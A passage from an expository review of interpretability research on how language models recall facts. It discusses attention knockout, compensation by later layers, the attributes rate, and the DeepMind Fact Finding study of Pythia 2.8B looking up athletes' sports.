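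The separation between relation and subject transfer is less clear in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall across languages. It defined the relation as specific tokens listed for each prompt, rather than everything outside the subject. In both English and non-English prompts, blocking attention to the subject and blocking attention to the relation each caused large drops in layers 10 to 20. The two effects could still peak at different layers within that range, but the relation's transfer was not confined to an earlier stage. Some of the separation in the original result may come from its broader definition of the relation, or the order may vary between models.

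### Information that takes another route

A knockout blocks only the direct connections in its window. Information about the subject may still reach "by" in a layer before or after the window. It can also travel through the tokens in between. For example, "owned" can attend to "Music" in one layer, and "by" can attend to "owned" in a later one. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that leakage through earlier layers is a limitation, and say this is why they block a range of layers instead of one. They add that if blocking a connection does serious damage, that connection is critical even if some information leaks past it.

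That reply holds for large drops but not for small ones, because blocking a connection the model uses can have little effect. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives an example. When the question came at the end of the prompt, stopping the answer position from reading it lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of its content. The study therefore interprets a knockout as measuring what the direct read adds to this leakage, not total access to the question. By the same reasoning, the shallow part of a curve from GPT-2 XL doesn't show that "by" receives nothing about Beats Music in those layers.

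Blocking attention to a position also blocks any information relayed there from earlier tokens, so the two drops don't cleanly separate the subject's information from the relation's. In a prompt that begins with the subject, "owned" may already carry information about Beats Music when "by" attends to it, so blocking "owned" can remove some of the subject's information along with the relation's. When the relation comes first, the subject tokens may carry information about the relation.

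One could test for relays by also blocking the indirect route. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which studies models that take audio input, separately blocks the connections from the audio to the text prompt, from the audio to the answer, and from the prompt to the answer. The equivalent for factual recall would be to stop "is" and "owned" from attending to "Beats Music" and compare the damage with that of the direct block. If the indirect block did almost no damage in any layers, relays through these tokens would be a minor concern.

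### Amplified weights and unnatural states

The probability might also drop because the block disturbs later computation. After a block, "by" receives amplified input from the remaining positions, and later layers process a vector unlike those in training. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* concludes from this that knockout measures how much a model degrades without a path, not whether the model normally uses it, and relies mostly on patching.

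Patching has a related problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common ways of altering internal vectors and found that all three produced vectors outside the model's natural range. This is harmless if the later computation ignores it, but they call it pernicious if it activates a dormant pathway, which is the problem Makelov and colleagues described.

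Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often interventions succeed through pathways that stay silent on ordinary prompts. They developed a test for this by planting such pathways in four language models. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, they found that at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30 percent for one type of intervention on one grammatical task. The test often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't show that interventions rarely succeed this way.

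These results are only indirect evidence about attention knockout, because both studies replaced or shifted vectors and did not change the attention mask. Patching can also mislead in a different way from knockout, since the error in patching is that the answer appears for a reason other than the one being tested, while in knockout it disappears for such a reason.

Blocking other connections tests whether the damage is specific to the connections being studied. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares its knockouts with blocks of randomly chosen connections in small models that process bracket sequences. In the experiment by Geva and colleagues, the subject and non-subject positions act as rough controls for each other. Blocking them causes drops in different layers, which a general sensitivity to blocking at the last position would not explain.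 But the comparison doesn't control for how much attention weight each block removes, and the first-position effect shows how much that could matter.

### Compensation by later layers

Compensation by later layers can make a connection look less important than it is, the opposite of the error that unnatural states can cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model on CounterFact prompts. It replaced the output of one attention layer at the last position with that layer's output from other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score changes once all the later layers have reacted to the replacement.

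For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the damage should spread to later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also compensated by lowering it less when attention had raised it less.

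Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If an attention layer there adds 2 points to the score of "Apple", removing its output would lower that score by only about 0.6 points. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

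Attention knockout also measures a total effect, so its drops may understate how much the model normally relies on a connection. The nine-layer window reduces this problem, because a backup head two layers after the original, as in the example, would usually fall within the same window and be unable to read the blocked positions either. But heads beyond the window and feedforward layers at the last position can still compensate. The 60 percent figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's normal reliance on the subject, since compensation lowers it and renormalization may raise it.

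Compensation may distort knockouts more in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped reversing it and instead wrote partly in the same direction, most strongly in early layers. They found the reversal in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2 or Phi, so it is unlikely to have affected the results for GPT-2 XL, although other kinds of compensation could have. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state it never otherwise enters, and that writing in the same direction may be a repair mechanism separate from the reversal.

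Compensation is one case of a more general problem, which is that a component's measured effect depends on the state of the other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for activation patching. In a GPT-2 circuit that copies names, these interactions hid the effects of some components and made others look more important than they were. Interactions also seem to hide effects in GPT-2 XL, where blocking attention to "owned" in any one layer has no effect, but blocking it in nine layers at once does.

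### Different ways of being right

Knockout experiments usually keep only prompts that the model answers correctly because, as *Direct or Mediated?* notes, the method is reliable only if accuracy is high before the intervention. But a correct answer doesn't have to come from memory. A model may place Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and judged that 510 probably allow such shortcuts. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact.

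They then built four sets of prompts and repeated the knockout on GPT-2 XL with the same nine-layer window. In the exact recall set, the answer is correct, concerns a popular subject, triggers none of their filters for shortcuts and ranks among the model's top three for at least five rewordings. In the guesswork set, the answer is of the right type but changes with the wording. In the heuristics set, the answer is consistent but concerns an invented person, so the model can't have memorized it. The generic set contains Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a fact.

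| Prompts | Largest fall when the subject is blocked | Fall when other positions are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

When the prompts are more likely to involve real recall, the result for the subject gets stronger and the result for the relation gets weaker. The subject result nearly vanishes for generic text, as expected. Saynova and colleagues conclude that early information from non-subject positions is less critical for exact recall than the original study suggested, and that the original averages seem to mix recall with guesswork. A fall of up to 45 percent is still substantial, so the early relation transfer remains relevant.

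Saynova and colleagues' sorting of prompts has weaknesses. The exact recall set contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 distinct facts, all the templates put the subject first, and the researchers admit that their filters miss some shortcuts. Within each set, the results also changed with the probability of the prediction, so some of the contrast between recall and guesswork could reflect the model's confidence rather than which mechanism it uses.

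The transfer from the subject can also occur when the answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the vectors that attention moves from the subject to the last position in LLaMA-3-8B, without blocking anything. In the middle layers, these vectors were equally large for correct answers and for false answers that the model had based on associations with the subject, but smaller for false answers unconnected to the subject. So a strong flow from "Music" to "by" indicates that the model is using what it associates with Beats Music, whether or not the association is true.

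## Measuring what the subject representation contains

Attention knockout shows that GPT-2 XL's prediction depends on information from the last subject position, but it doesn't show whether the vector there only identifies Beats Music or already encodes facts about it. To find out, Geva and colleagues projected the vector onto the vocabulary and measured how many of its top tokens relate to the subject.

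### From top tokens to a rate

At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector at the last token of "Iron Man" projects to tokens that include "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "comics", "suit", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, the tokens for the American football player Joe Montana include "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "throws". None of these words appears in either name, so the vectors evidently reflect what the models learned about the subjects in training.

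Striking examples are easy to pick out, so Geva and colleagues devised a score, the attributes rate. They avoided human ratings because raters often disagree about how closely two words are related. Instead, they built a set of words $\mathcal{A}_s$ for each subject $s$ from English Wikipedia. A search algorithm retrieved 100 paragraphs per subject, and they kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section, about 58 on average for the GPT-2 XL sample. They then split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words such as "the", and tokens shorter than three characters. This left about 1,150 tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's top 50 tokens that belong to this set:

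$$\text{rate}(\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}) = \frac{\left|\,\text{Top}_{50}(\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell} E^{\top}) \cap \mathcal{A}_s\right|}{50}$$

The published list for Iron Man has twelve tokens: the eight above and "Mark", "2020", "2" and "3". The two single digits are too short to be in any word set, although they may well refer to the film's sequels. If the Wikipedia paragraphs contain all the other words except "2020", nine of the twelve tokens count, a rate of 75 percent. The full top 50 would probably score lower, because the list shows only selected examples. If 23 of the 50 tokens matched, the rate would be 46 percent.

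For comparison, 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would score about 2.3 percent. This baseline is too easy to beat because the word sets probably contain many general words, such as "government" or "career", that could rank highly even if the vector encoded nothing specific to the subject.

### How the rate varies with depth and position

In both models, the rate at the last subject position rises through the layers and comes close to 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it is well above the rates at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the last position. Blocking attention to the subject also hurt predictions most in the layers with high rates. So the vector at "Music" already projects to many related words by the time the last position takes in the critical information from it.

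Some of these words could come directly from the embeddings of the name's tokens. "iPod", for instance, is a single token that is informative without any context. Geva and colleagues therefore computed the rate for the embeddings alone, before any layer has processed them:

| Vector projected | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the subject's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Subject's highest-scoring single token | 19.3% | 28.6% |
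| Last subject position, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The layers clearly add something to the embeddings, but the embeddings also contribute, especially in GPT-J, where the best single token already reaches more than half of the final rate. The filters Geva and colleagues describe also don't remove the subject's own name from the word set, so "iPod", a top token for "iPod Classic" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, can count as one of the subject's attributes.

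The exact rate depends on the word sets. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) built their own sets from Wikipedia snippets and measured LLaMA-7B and ten instruction-tuned versions of it. The rate peaked at about 30 percent and fell after layer 25. They suspect that their results differ from the original study's because they used different snippets and prompts, but they couldn't check because the original data was unpublished.

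The rate in LLaMA might fall in the later layers for a simpler reason. *Patchscopes* (2024), which also reads attributes from subject vectors, suggests that vectors in these layers shift toward predicting the next token, which would make other attributes harder to read. If so, the fall would not mean that the model had lost its earlier information about the subject.

### Related words and facts

A vector can score well on this measure without encoding any particular fact. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist". These look like words about Southeast Asia in general, and any of them would count as an attribute if it appeared in one of the paragraphs about Sukarno. The rate also doesn't measure how a word relates to the subject. Paragraphs about Beats Music could mention both its owner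 and its competitors, and the model has to distinguish them to name the owner. Exact matching also misses close synonyms, and later tests on newer models use a similarity-based metric instead.

A useful control compares a subject's words with those of a different subject. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, did this for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They projected each layer's feedforward output at the last subject position and measured how much more it favored the subject's own words than another subject's. In every model, the output of the best layer favored the subject's own words, so the effect isn't just a preference for general vocabulary. The effect was weakest in GPT-2 XL, with peak differences of 0.073 for words from a dataset of facts and 0.040 for words from Wikipedia. The largest peak in any model was 0.395.

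Kukreja and colleagues excluded the correct answer and other valid answers from their word sets. Their result therefore supports the idea that the subject representation contains subject-specific associations, but it does not show whether these include the attribute the prompt asks for. They also found that ordinary nouns such as "computers" receive the same enrichment in irrelevant sentences. Enrichment seems to be a general response to meaningful words more than a mechanism specific to factual questions.

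*Patchscopes* comes closer to testing specific facts. It takes the vector at the last token of "United States" from GPT-J's run on an unrelated sentence and inserts it in place of "x" in a new prompt, "The largest city in x". The test succeeds if New York City appears in the next 20 tokens the model generates. On average across source layers, the method recovered 51.0 percent of countries' currencies and 47.8 percent of companies' chief executives, but only 18.4 percent of stars' constellations.

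These results show that the subject vector is enough for GPT-J to produce many specific facts, which a list of related words can't show. But the layers after the insertion process the vector further and may retrieve the fact themselves. *Patchscopes* acknowledges this and claims only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later computation. The test was also lenient, since an attempt succeeded if inserting the vector at any layer of the new run gave the answer.

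The attributes rate is also a doubtful measure of how much a model knows. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, trained versions of Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 XL on text from different academic fields and found that the rate in the last layer did not correlate with the models' performance on a benchmark of artificial intelligence knowledge. This is weak evidence against the original use of the measure, because the subjects were topics such as "machine learning" instead of named entities, and vectors in the last layer are the most specialized for predicting the next token.

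### Unreliable projections in early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) adds to the evidence that early-layer projections are unreliable. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the top ranks in these projections, most likely just because there are tens of thousands of them. A projection that returns nearly arbitrary tokens will have a low attributes rate whatever the vector encodes, so part of the rise in that rate across layers could come from the projection becoming more accurate.

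A second problem persists into much later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that, in GPT-Neo, the projection systematically favors some tokens over others until the very end of the network. If a favored token is in many of the word sets, it raises the rate for unrelated subjects too.

Geva and colleagues accept that the projection is only approximate but doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The low rate for the embeddings is fairly convincing evidence in GPT-2 XL, which uses the same matrix $E$ for its input embeddings and output scores, so the projection should be meaningful there. The rise in the last layers is slightly harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues note that the original code read the final layer after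 the model's last normalization step, so the final value isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

At most, the reply shows that related words become more prominent somewhere between the embeddings and the upper layers. It doesn't show at which depth the model adds them. The comparison between positions is more reliable, because all positions in a layer go through the same projection. If the projection generally works better at greater depth, that still can't explain why "Music" scores higher than the token after it.

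In GPT-2 XL, the tokens projected from the vector for the ice hockey player Mark Messier at layer 25 include "Jr", "Sr", "era", "senior" and "Clarence", but none relate to hockey. At layer 35, they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". These lists don't show whether the layers in between retrieved Messier's sport or the vector at layer 25 already encoded it in a form that the projection doesn't reveal.

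### Removing feedforward and attention updates

Geva and colleagues used an intervention, sublayer knockout, to find out which components the related words depend on. At the last subject position, they set the output of the feedforward layer to zero in ten consecutive layers, a little over a fifth of GPT-2 XL's depth:

$$\mathbf{m}_i^{k} = \mathbf{0} \qquad \text{for } k = \ell, \ldots, \ell + 9$$

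They ran the rest of the model as usual and computed the attributes rate at layer 40. They then repeated the experiment, setting the attention outputs $\mathbf{a}_i^{k}$ to zero instead. Measuring the rate only at a late layer avoids the least reliable projections, even when the intervention is in the early layers.

Removing the early feedforward outputs lowered the rate by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent. If the normal rate is 50 percent, it would fall to about 6 percent without the early feedforward outputs, barely above the 4.1 percent for the mean embedding, and would stay above 35 percent without the attention outputs. Geva and colleagues found similar trends at other layers and in GPT-J, where they measured the rate at layer 22.

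Attention may matter more than its smaller effect suggests. Information about "Iron" can reach the vector at "Man" only through attention, but if this fails within the ten-layer window, it can still happen in another layer.

The 88 percent drop also has two possible causes. Let a tilde mark values in the altered run. As long as the window ends before layer 40, the vector there is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{40} = \mathbf{x}_i^{40} - \sum_{k=\ell}^{\ell+9} \mathbf{m}_i^{k} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{40} (\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_i^{k} - \mathbf{a}_i^{k}) + \sum_{k=\ell+10}^{40} (\tilde{\mathbf{m}}_i^{k} - \mathbf{m}_i^{k})$$

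The first sum is what the early feedforward layers wrote. The other two sums are changes in the later layers' outputs, caused by the change in their input. If the early layers wrote "hockey" into the vector, removing their output deletes it directly. If they only combined "Mark" and "Messier" into a representation of one person, and layers 26 to 35 then looked up his sport, removing the early layers' output would prevent the lookup, and the rate would also fall. One could separate these effects by subtracting the early outputs only from the vector used for the projection, leaving the input to later layers intact.

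Some evidence suggests that early layers identify the subject. In an example from *Patchscopes*, the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna generated descriptions from the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". It described a country in the United Kingdom when given vectors from layers 1 and 2, a royal title with those from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. If GPT-2 XL works similarly, zeroing its first ten feedforward layers would disrupt name recognition as well as any attribute lookup.

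But early layers also seem to add some related words directly. Geva and colleagues examined the value vectors that contribute most at the last subject position in GPT-2 XL. For Leonard Bernstein, one vector in layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the ice hockey player Brett Hull, another vector in the same layer promotes "hockey" and "NHL". These examples are hand-picked, and the words tend to describe a field more than a person. For the English footballer Mark Walters, a vector in layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports.

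In the comparison by Kukreja and colleagues, which covered five models and two kinds of word set, nine of the ten peaks for subjects fell in roughly the last third of the network. The exception was GPT-2 XL with words from Wikipedia, where the peak was in the first layer. The late peaks suggest that later feedforward layers do much of the enrichment in the other models, but this measure also relies on projection, so it may miss early contributions.

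Setting an output to zero can also disturb later computation, as attention knockout can. Zeroing attention outputs instead is a partial control, because it shows that not every ten-layer deletion sharply lowers the rate. But if early feedforward outputs are larger than attention outputs, deleting them distorts the vector more, regardless of what information they carry.

In a related experiment, Kukreja and colleagues cancelled the early feedforward outputs at the subject. This lowered the correct answer's score before the softmax by 3.10 to 5.46 across their five models, which divides its unnormalized probability by about 22 to 235. The score also fell when they replaced the outputs with other activations, so the drop isn't specific to cancelling them. They caution that both interventions affect everything in the outputs, including content unrelated to the subject's attributes.

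### Three meanings of enrichment

The word "enrichment" can cover three separate claims: that a subject's attributes are decodable from the vector at the last subject position, that feedforward layers added them, and that the model later uses them to answer. Each could be true without the next. For example, attention rather than feedforward layers could have made "Apple" decodable at "Music", or feedforward layers could have added it without any later head using it.

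The attributes rate tests whether attributes can be decoded from the subject representation, using related words as a proxy. Sublayer knockout is a weak test of whether feedforward layers add these words to the representation. It shows that the words don't become readable without the early feedforward layers, but later layers could still supply many of them. Neither experiment tests whether the model uses the words, because both measure only the vector at the subject, not the prediction at "by".

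Fierro and colleagues found a higher attributes rate in all ten instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B than in the original model. Yet some of the tuned versions were no more consistent than the original when asked for the same fact in different words. Having more related words in the subject vector was evidently not enough to make the answers more consistent.

To show that the model uses the subject vector, an experiment has to measure the model's answers. One such result is the drop in the answer's score that Kukreja and colleagues report. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* reports another from four open-weight models, in which removing what relation-sensitive attention heads read from the last subject token impaired predictions that had been correct. Geva and colleagues also found that attention often can't extract the answer from subject vectors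 taken from earlier layers.

All three results are consistent with the vector encoding the subject's identity in a form that later heads can convert into the answer without using the readable words. A more direct test would remove one attribute from the vector, such as the owner of Beats Music, and check that the model can still correctly output the company's industry and products. This test is easier for a relation with only a few possible answers, such as the sport an athlete plays.

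## How early layers of Pythia look up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, follows a single attribute, the sport an athlete plays, from the athlete's name to the model's answer. The attributes rate, by contrast, counts related words of any kind. The team also tried to explain how individual neurons look up the sport, but mostly failed.

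The study used Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, because it was the smallest model that could accurately name the sport of many athletes. Each prompt opened with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and then gave a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example showed that the answer should be a sport, without favoring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the test. Each sport's name was a single token, and using only three sports meant there were many athletes for each.

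The team started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. The threshold was meant to reduce lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random would still be right for about a third of the athletes it didn't know.

### Why the model must combine the two names

Many people share a first name or a surname. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" are three different people, so the model can't rely on what it has stored for "Adam" or "Smith" alone. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for the step that turns several tokens into one meaningful unit.

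Attention can bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", but adding the two vectors together isn't enough. Suppose the vector for a name is just the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and the model computes a basketball score from it with a linear function $s$. Then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides contain the same four names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball. If both of their scores are above some threshold, at least one score on the right must be above it too, even if neither Michael Duncan nor Tim Jordan plays basketball. To avoid such errors, the model needs a non-linear step, which the feedforward layers can provide.

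### From the answer back to the name

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the model's output. For each attention head and feedforward layer, they replaced its output at the last position with its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. The replacement changed only the component's direct contribution to the final scores, and the inputs to all other components stayed the same. This technique, called path patching, measures how much a component's own output favors the correct sport.

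Only a few components had much effect, including six attention heads that mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name or to resting positions earlier in the prompt. Head 20 in layer 16 was the most important. It carried the sport from the name to the last position and also wrote to the name's position, where the other five heads read much of the information they used.

Because the head's value-output matrix and the model's output matrix are both linear, the team could multiply them to get a classifier directly from the model's weights. For a vector $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}$ at the name's last token, it gives three scores:

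$$s_t = (\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell})\, W_{VO}^{16,20}\, \mathbf{e}_t^{\top}, \qquad t \in \{\text{baseball}, \text{basketball}, \text{football}\}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell}$ is the average vector at that layer and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the output matrix's row for the sport. These three scores are a three-dimensional linear code for the sport. Replacing everything the model computes from layer 16 onward with these scores lowered accuracy only from 100 to 98 percent. Accuracy fell partly because the head attends to an earlier token for some athletes, possibly those the model recognizes before the name is complete.

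### Reducing the lookup to five feedforward layers

Applied to earlier layers, the same classifier was about 90 percent accurate by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The team then removed parts of the model to see what the lookup needs. They gave it only the athlete's name, and from layer 2 onward they replaced the attention outputs with their averages. Neither change did much harm, although removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. Accuracy fell gradually as they simplified the model further:

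| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on the athletes selected | 100% |
| Head 20's classifier replaces everything from layer 16 | 98% |
| Also: name only, no attention from layer 2, feedforward layers up to 15 | 94% |
| The same, stopping at feedforward layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, without feedforward layer 1 | 81% |

For names of exactly two tokens, they could also fix the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at their average values. Leaving out constant terms, the reduced model is then

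$$\mathbf{h}_1 = \mathbf{f}(\text{first}) + \mathbf{g}(\text{last}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_k = \mathbf{h}_{k-1} + \mathbf{m}_k(\mathbf{h}_{k-1}) \quad \text{for } k = 2, \ldots, 6$$

where $\mathbf{m}_k$ is the output of feedforward layer $k$. The surname vector $\mathbf{g}$ is the token's embedding plus the output of feedforward layer 0. As in GPT-J, feedforward layers in Pythia don't see their own layer's attention output, so layer 0's feedforward output depends on the token alone and amounts to a second embedding. The first-name vector $\mathbf{f}$ is what the attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring from the previous position. The two vectors lie in different subspaces, which lets the model distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

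This reduced model picks the right sport for 86 percent of the athletes, compared with about a third by chance. The dataset includes only athletes whose sport the full model identifies correctly, so the figure measures how much of the full model's recall the reduced model preserves, not how many athletes' sports Pythia can recall.

Layers outside the five also contribute. Feedforward layers 8, 11 and 13 strongly affect what head 20 reads, and including layers up to 15 raised accuracy from 85 to 94 percent. The team believes these later layers mainly amplify a sport that earlier layers have already looked up. Feedforward layer 1 seems to help the extracting heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete, and therefore whether there is a sport to extract.

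For this one attribute, the evidence supports all three parts of the enrichment claim: the sport can be decoded at the name, feedforward layers put it there, and a later head uses it. It also weakens the alternative that the vector contains only the athlete's identity, which the heads then convert into a sport. The team trained other classifiers on some of the athletes and tested them on the rest, and these did well by layer 6. A classifier that had only learned which identity goes with which sport would fail on new athletes, so the vectors must share a code for each sport.

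This case is weaker evidence of how models recall other facts. Only three sports are possible here, and the selection favors athletes the model recognizes confidently. A model might retrieve a company's owner differently, since the answer could be any of thousands of names. Nanda and colleagues expect a similar mechanism whenever a model recognizes an entity and recalls its attributes, but not necessarily for questions that require several steps of reasoning.

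### Could single neurons do the lookup in one step?

The simplest way for a neuron to combine two tokens is to act as an AND gate:

$$n = \max\big(0,\; [\text{first name is Michael}] + [\text{surname is Jordan}] - 1\big)$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. One neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret but wasteful. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues expect that Pythia 2.8B stores more than 50,000 facts of all kinds.

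Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. A neuron used for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would respond to either first name paired with either surname, including Tim Jordan. If every athlete activates a different combination of neurons, these errors mostly cancel out and the neurons' outputs add up to the correct sport.

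Facts suit this kind of compression because the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token. Superposition is also compatible with the view of feedforward layers as key-value memories because, as Beckmann points out, an association can hold between directions in activation space even if no single neuron matches either one. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes how to construct feedforward layers that, for some embeddings, store facts as compactly as information theory allows.

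The Google DeepMind team first tested whether Pythia uses AND neurons in superposition to go straight from the tokens to the facts, which they called single-step detokenization. If it did, none of the five layers would build on another's results. But when the team replaced the signal from one feedforward layer to another with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2. By itself, this is fairly weak evidence against single-step detokenization, because layer 2 might only apply the same fixed transformation to every name, which later layers might depend on.

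Single-step detokenization also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because the model has to recognize "Michael Jordan" in the same way each time. The team took nine facts about Jordan that the model knew and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another, and the only pair of facts with a moderate correlation was his draft year and the year he played in the Olympics. This result is hard to reconcile with one shared set of Jordan neurons, although it comes from a single athlete and other neurons could have compensated and hidden some effects.

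A third test asked where the model computes the AND. For any neuron, the team compared its average activation $\bar{n}$ across four groups of names:

$$\bar{n}(\text{Michael Jordan}) - \bar{n}(\text{other Jordans}) - \bar{n}(\text{other Michaels}) + \bar{n}(\text{neither})$$

The result is zero if the neuron only adds up the two names, and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ if it is a perfect AND gate. The team measured this quantity before and after each neuron's non-linear function to separate neurons that compute an AND from those that pass on one computed earlier. ANDs computed by the neurons that write directly to head 20's classifier accounted for a median of only about 23 percent of the total effect there, so most of the combining must happen in earlier neurons, whose results later ones build on. The team made many subjective choices in designing this measure and doesn't want to rely on it too heavily,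 but all three tests are evidence against the names being combined in a single step.

### Scrambling the name before the lookup

The team's other hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that the first layers scramble the summed tokens into a vector nearly unrelated to the vector for any other name, much as a hash function turns similar inputs into very different outputs. Later layers then use the scrambled vector to look up the athlete's sport. This would solve the Michael Duncan problem, because his vector would no longer be predictable from those of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

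Classifiers that read the sport from the vector improved fairly smoothly across the layers when tested on held-out athletes, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. They already scored about 50 percent on the summed tokens, before any of the five layers, probably because some surnames are distinctive. Under strict scrambling, which ignores what a name means, the sport should not be readable until the lookup begins. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, a difference that pure scrambling would not produce.

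Another test did find scrambling. The team compared the midpoint of the vectors for two athletes' names with the midpoint after swapping their surnames. The midpoints coincide if a layer only adds up the names, and are as far apart as they would be for unrelated names if it scrambles them completely. The outputs of most of the five layers were 60 to 70 percent of the way to complete scrambling, compared with 20 to 40 percent for layers with randomly shuffled weights. Training therefore seems to have made these layers scramble names more, but that doesn't show that scrambling is their main purpose.

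The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. When they compared baseball players with other athletes, it responded more strongly to the baseball player in 88.7 percent of pairs. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of the neuron's role is to amplify a baseball signal that is already present, but it still responded more strongly to the baseball player in 83 percent of pairs after the team removed the main directions carrying that signal from its input weights. The neuron also responded to things other than baseball, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

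A weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers both scramble the name and add some information about the sport, fits all of these results, but it would also fit almost any others. In one attempt to test it, the team removed the part of each athlete's vector that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron still ranked baseball players higher about 60 percent of the time, which seemed to show that it was looking up something unique to each athlete. The team later realized that this procedure can leave behind part of a shared baseball signal when the vectors are noisy.

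The project took about six to seven months of full-time work, and the team essentially gave up on a neuron-level explanation. One practical obstacle was that they had only 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit the data.

### Memorized facts may have no meaningful steps

The failure may have a deeper cause. The Google DeepMind team distinguishes tasks that a network can solve with general rules from pure memorization tasks, where earlier examples don't help with new ones. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

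An explanation of a neural circuit usually breaks the computation into meaningful steps. In an image classifier, an early neuron might detect a vertical edge, which helps to identify many different objects. In a pure memorization task, the names have no shared property that the network could detect and use to find the answer. Listing a neuron's activation for every name, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, describes the neuron exactly, but the list is another lookup table and explains no more than the original list of facts.

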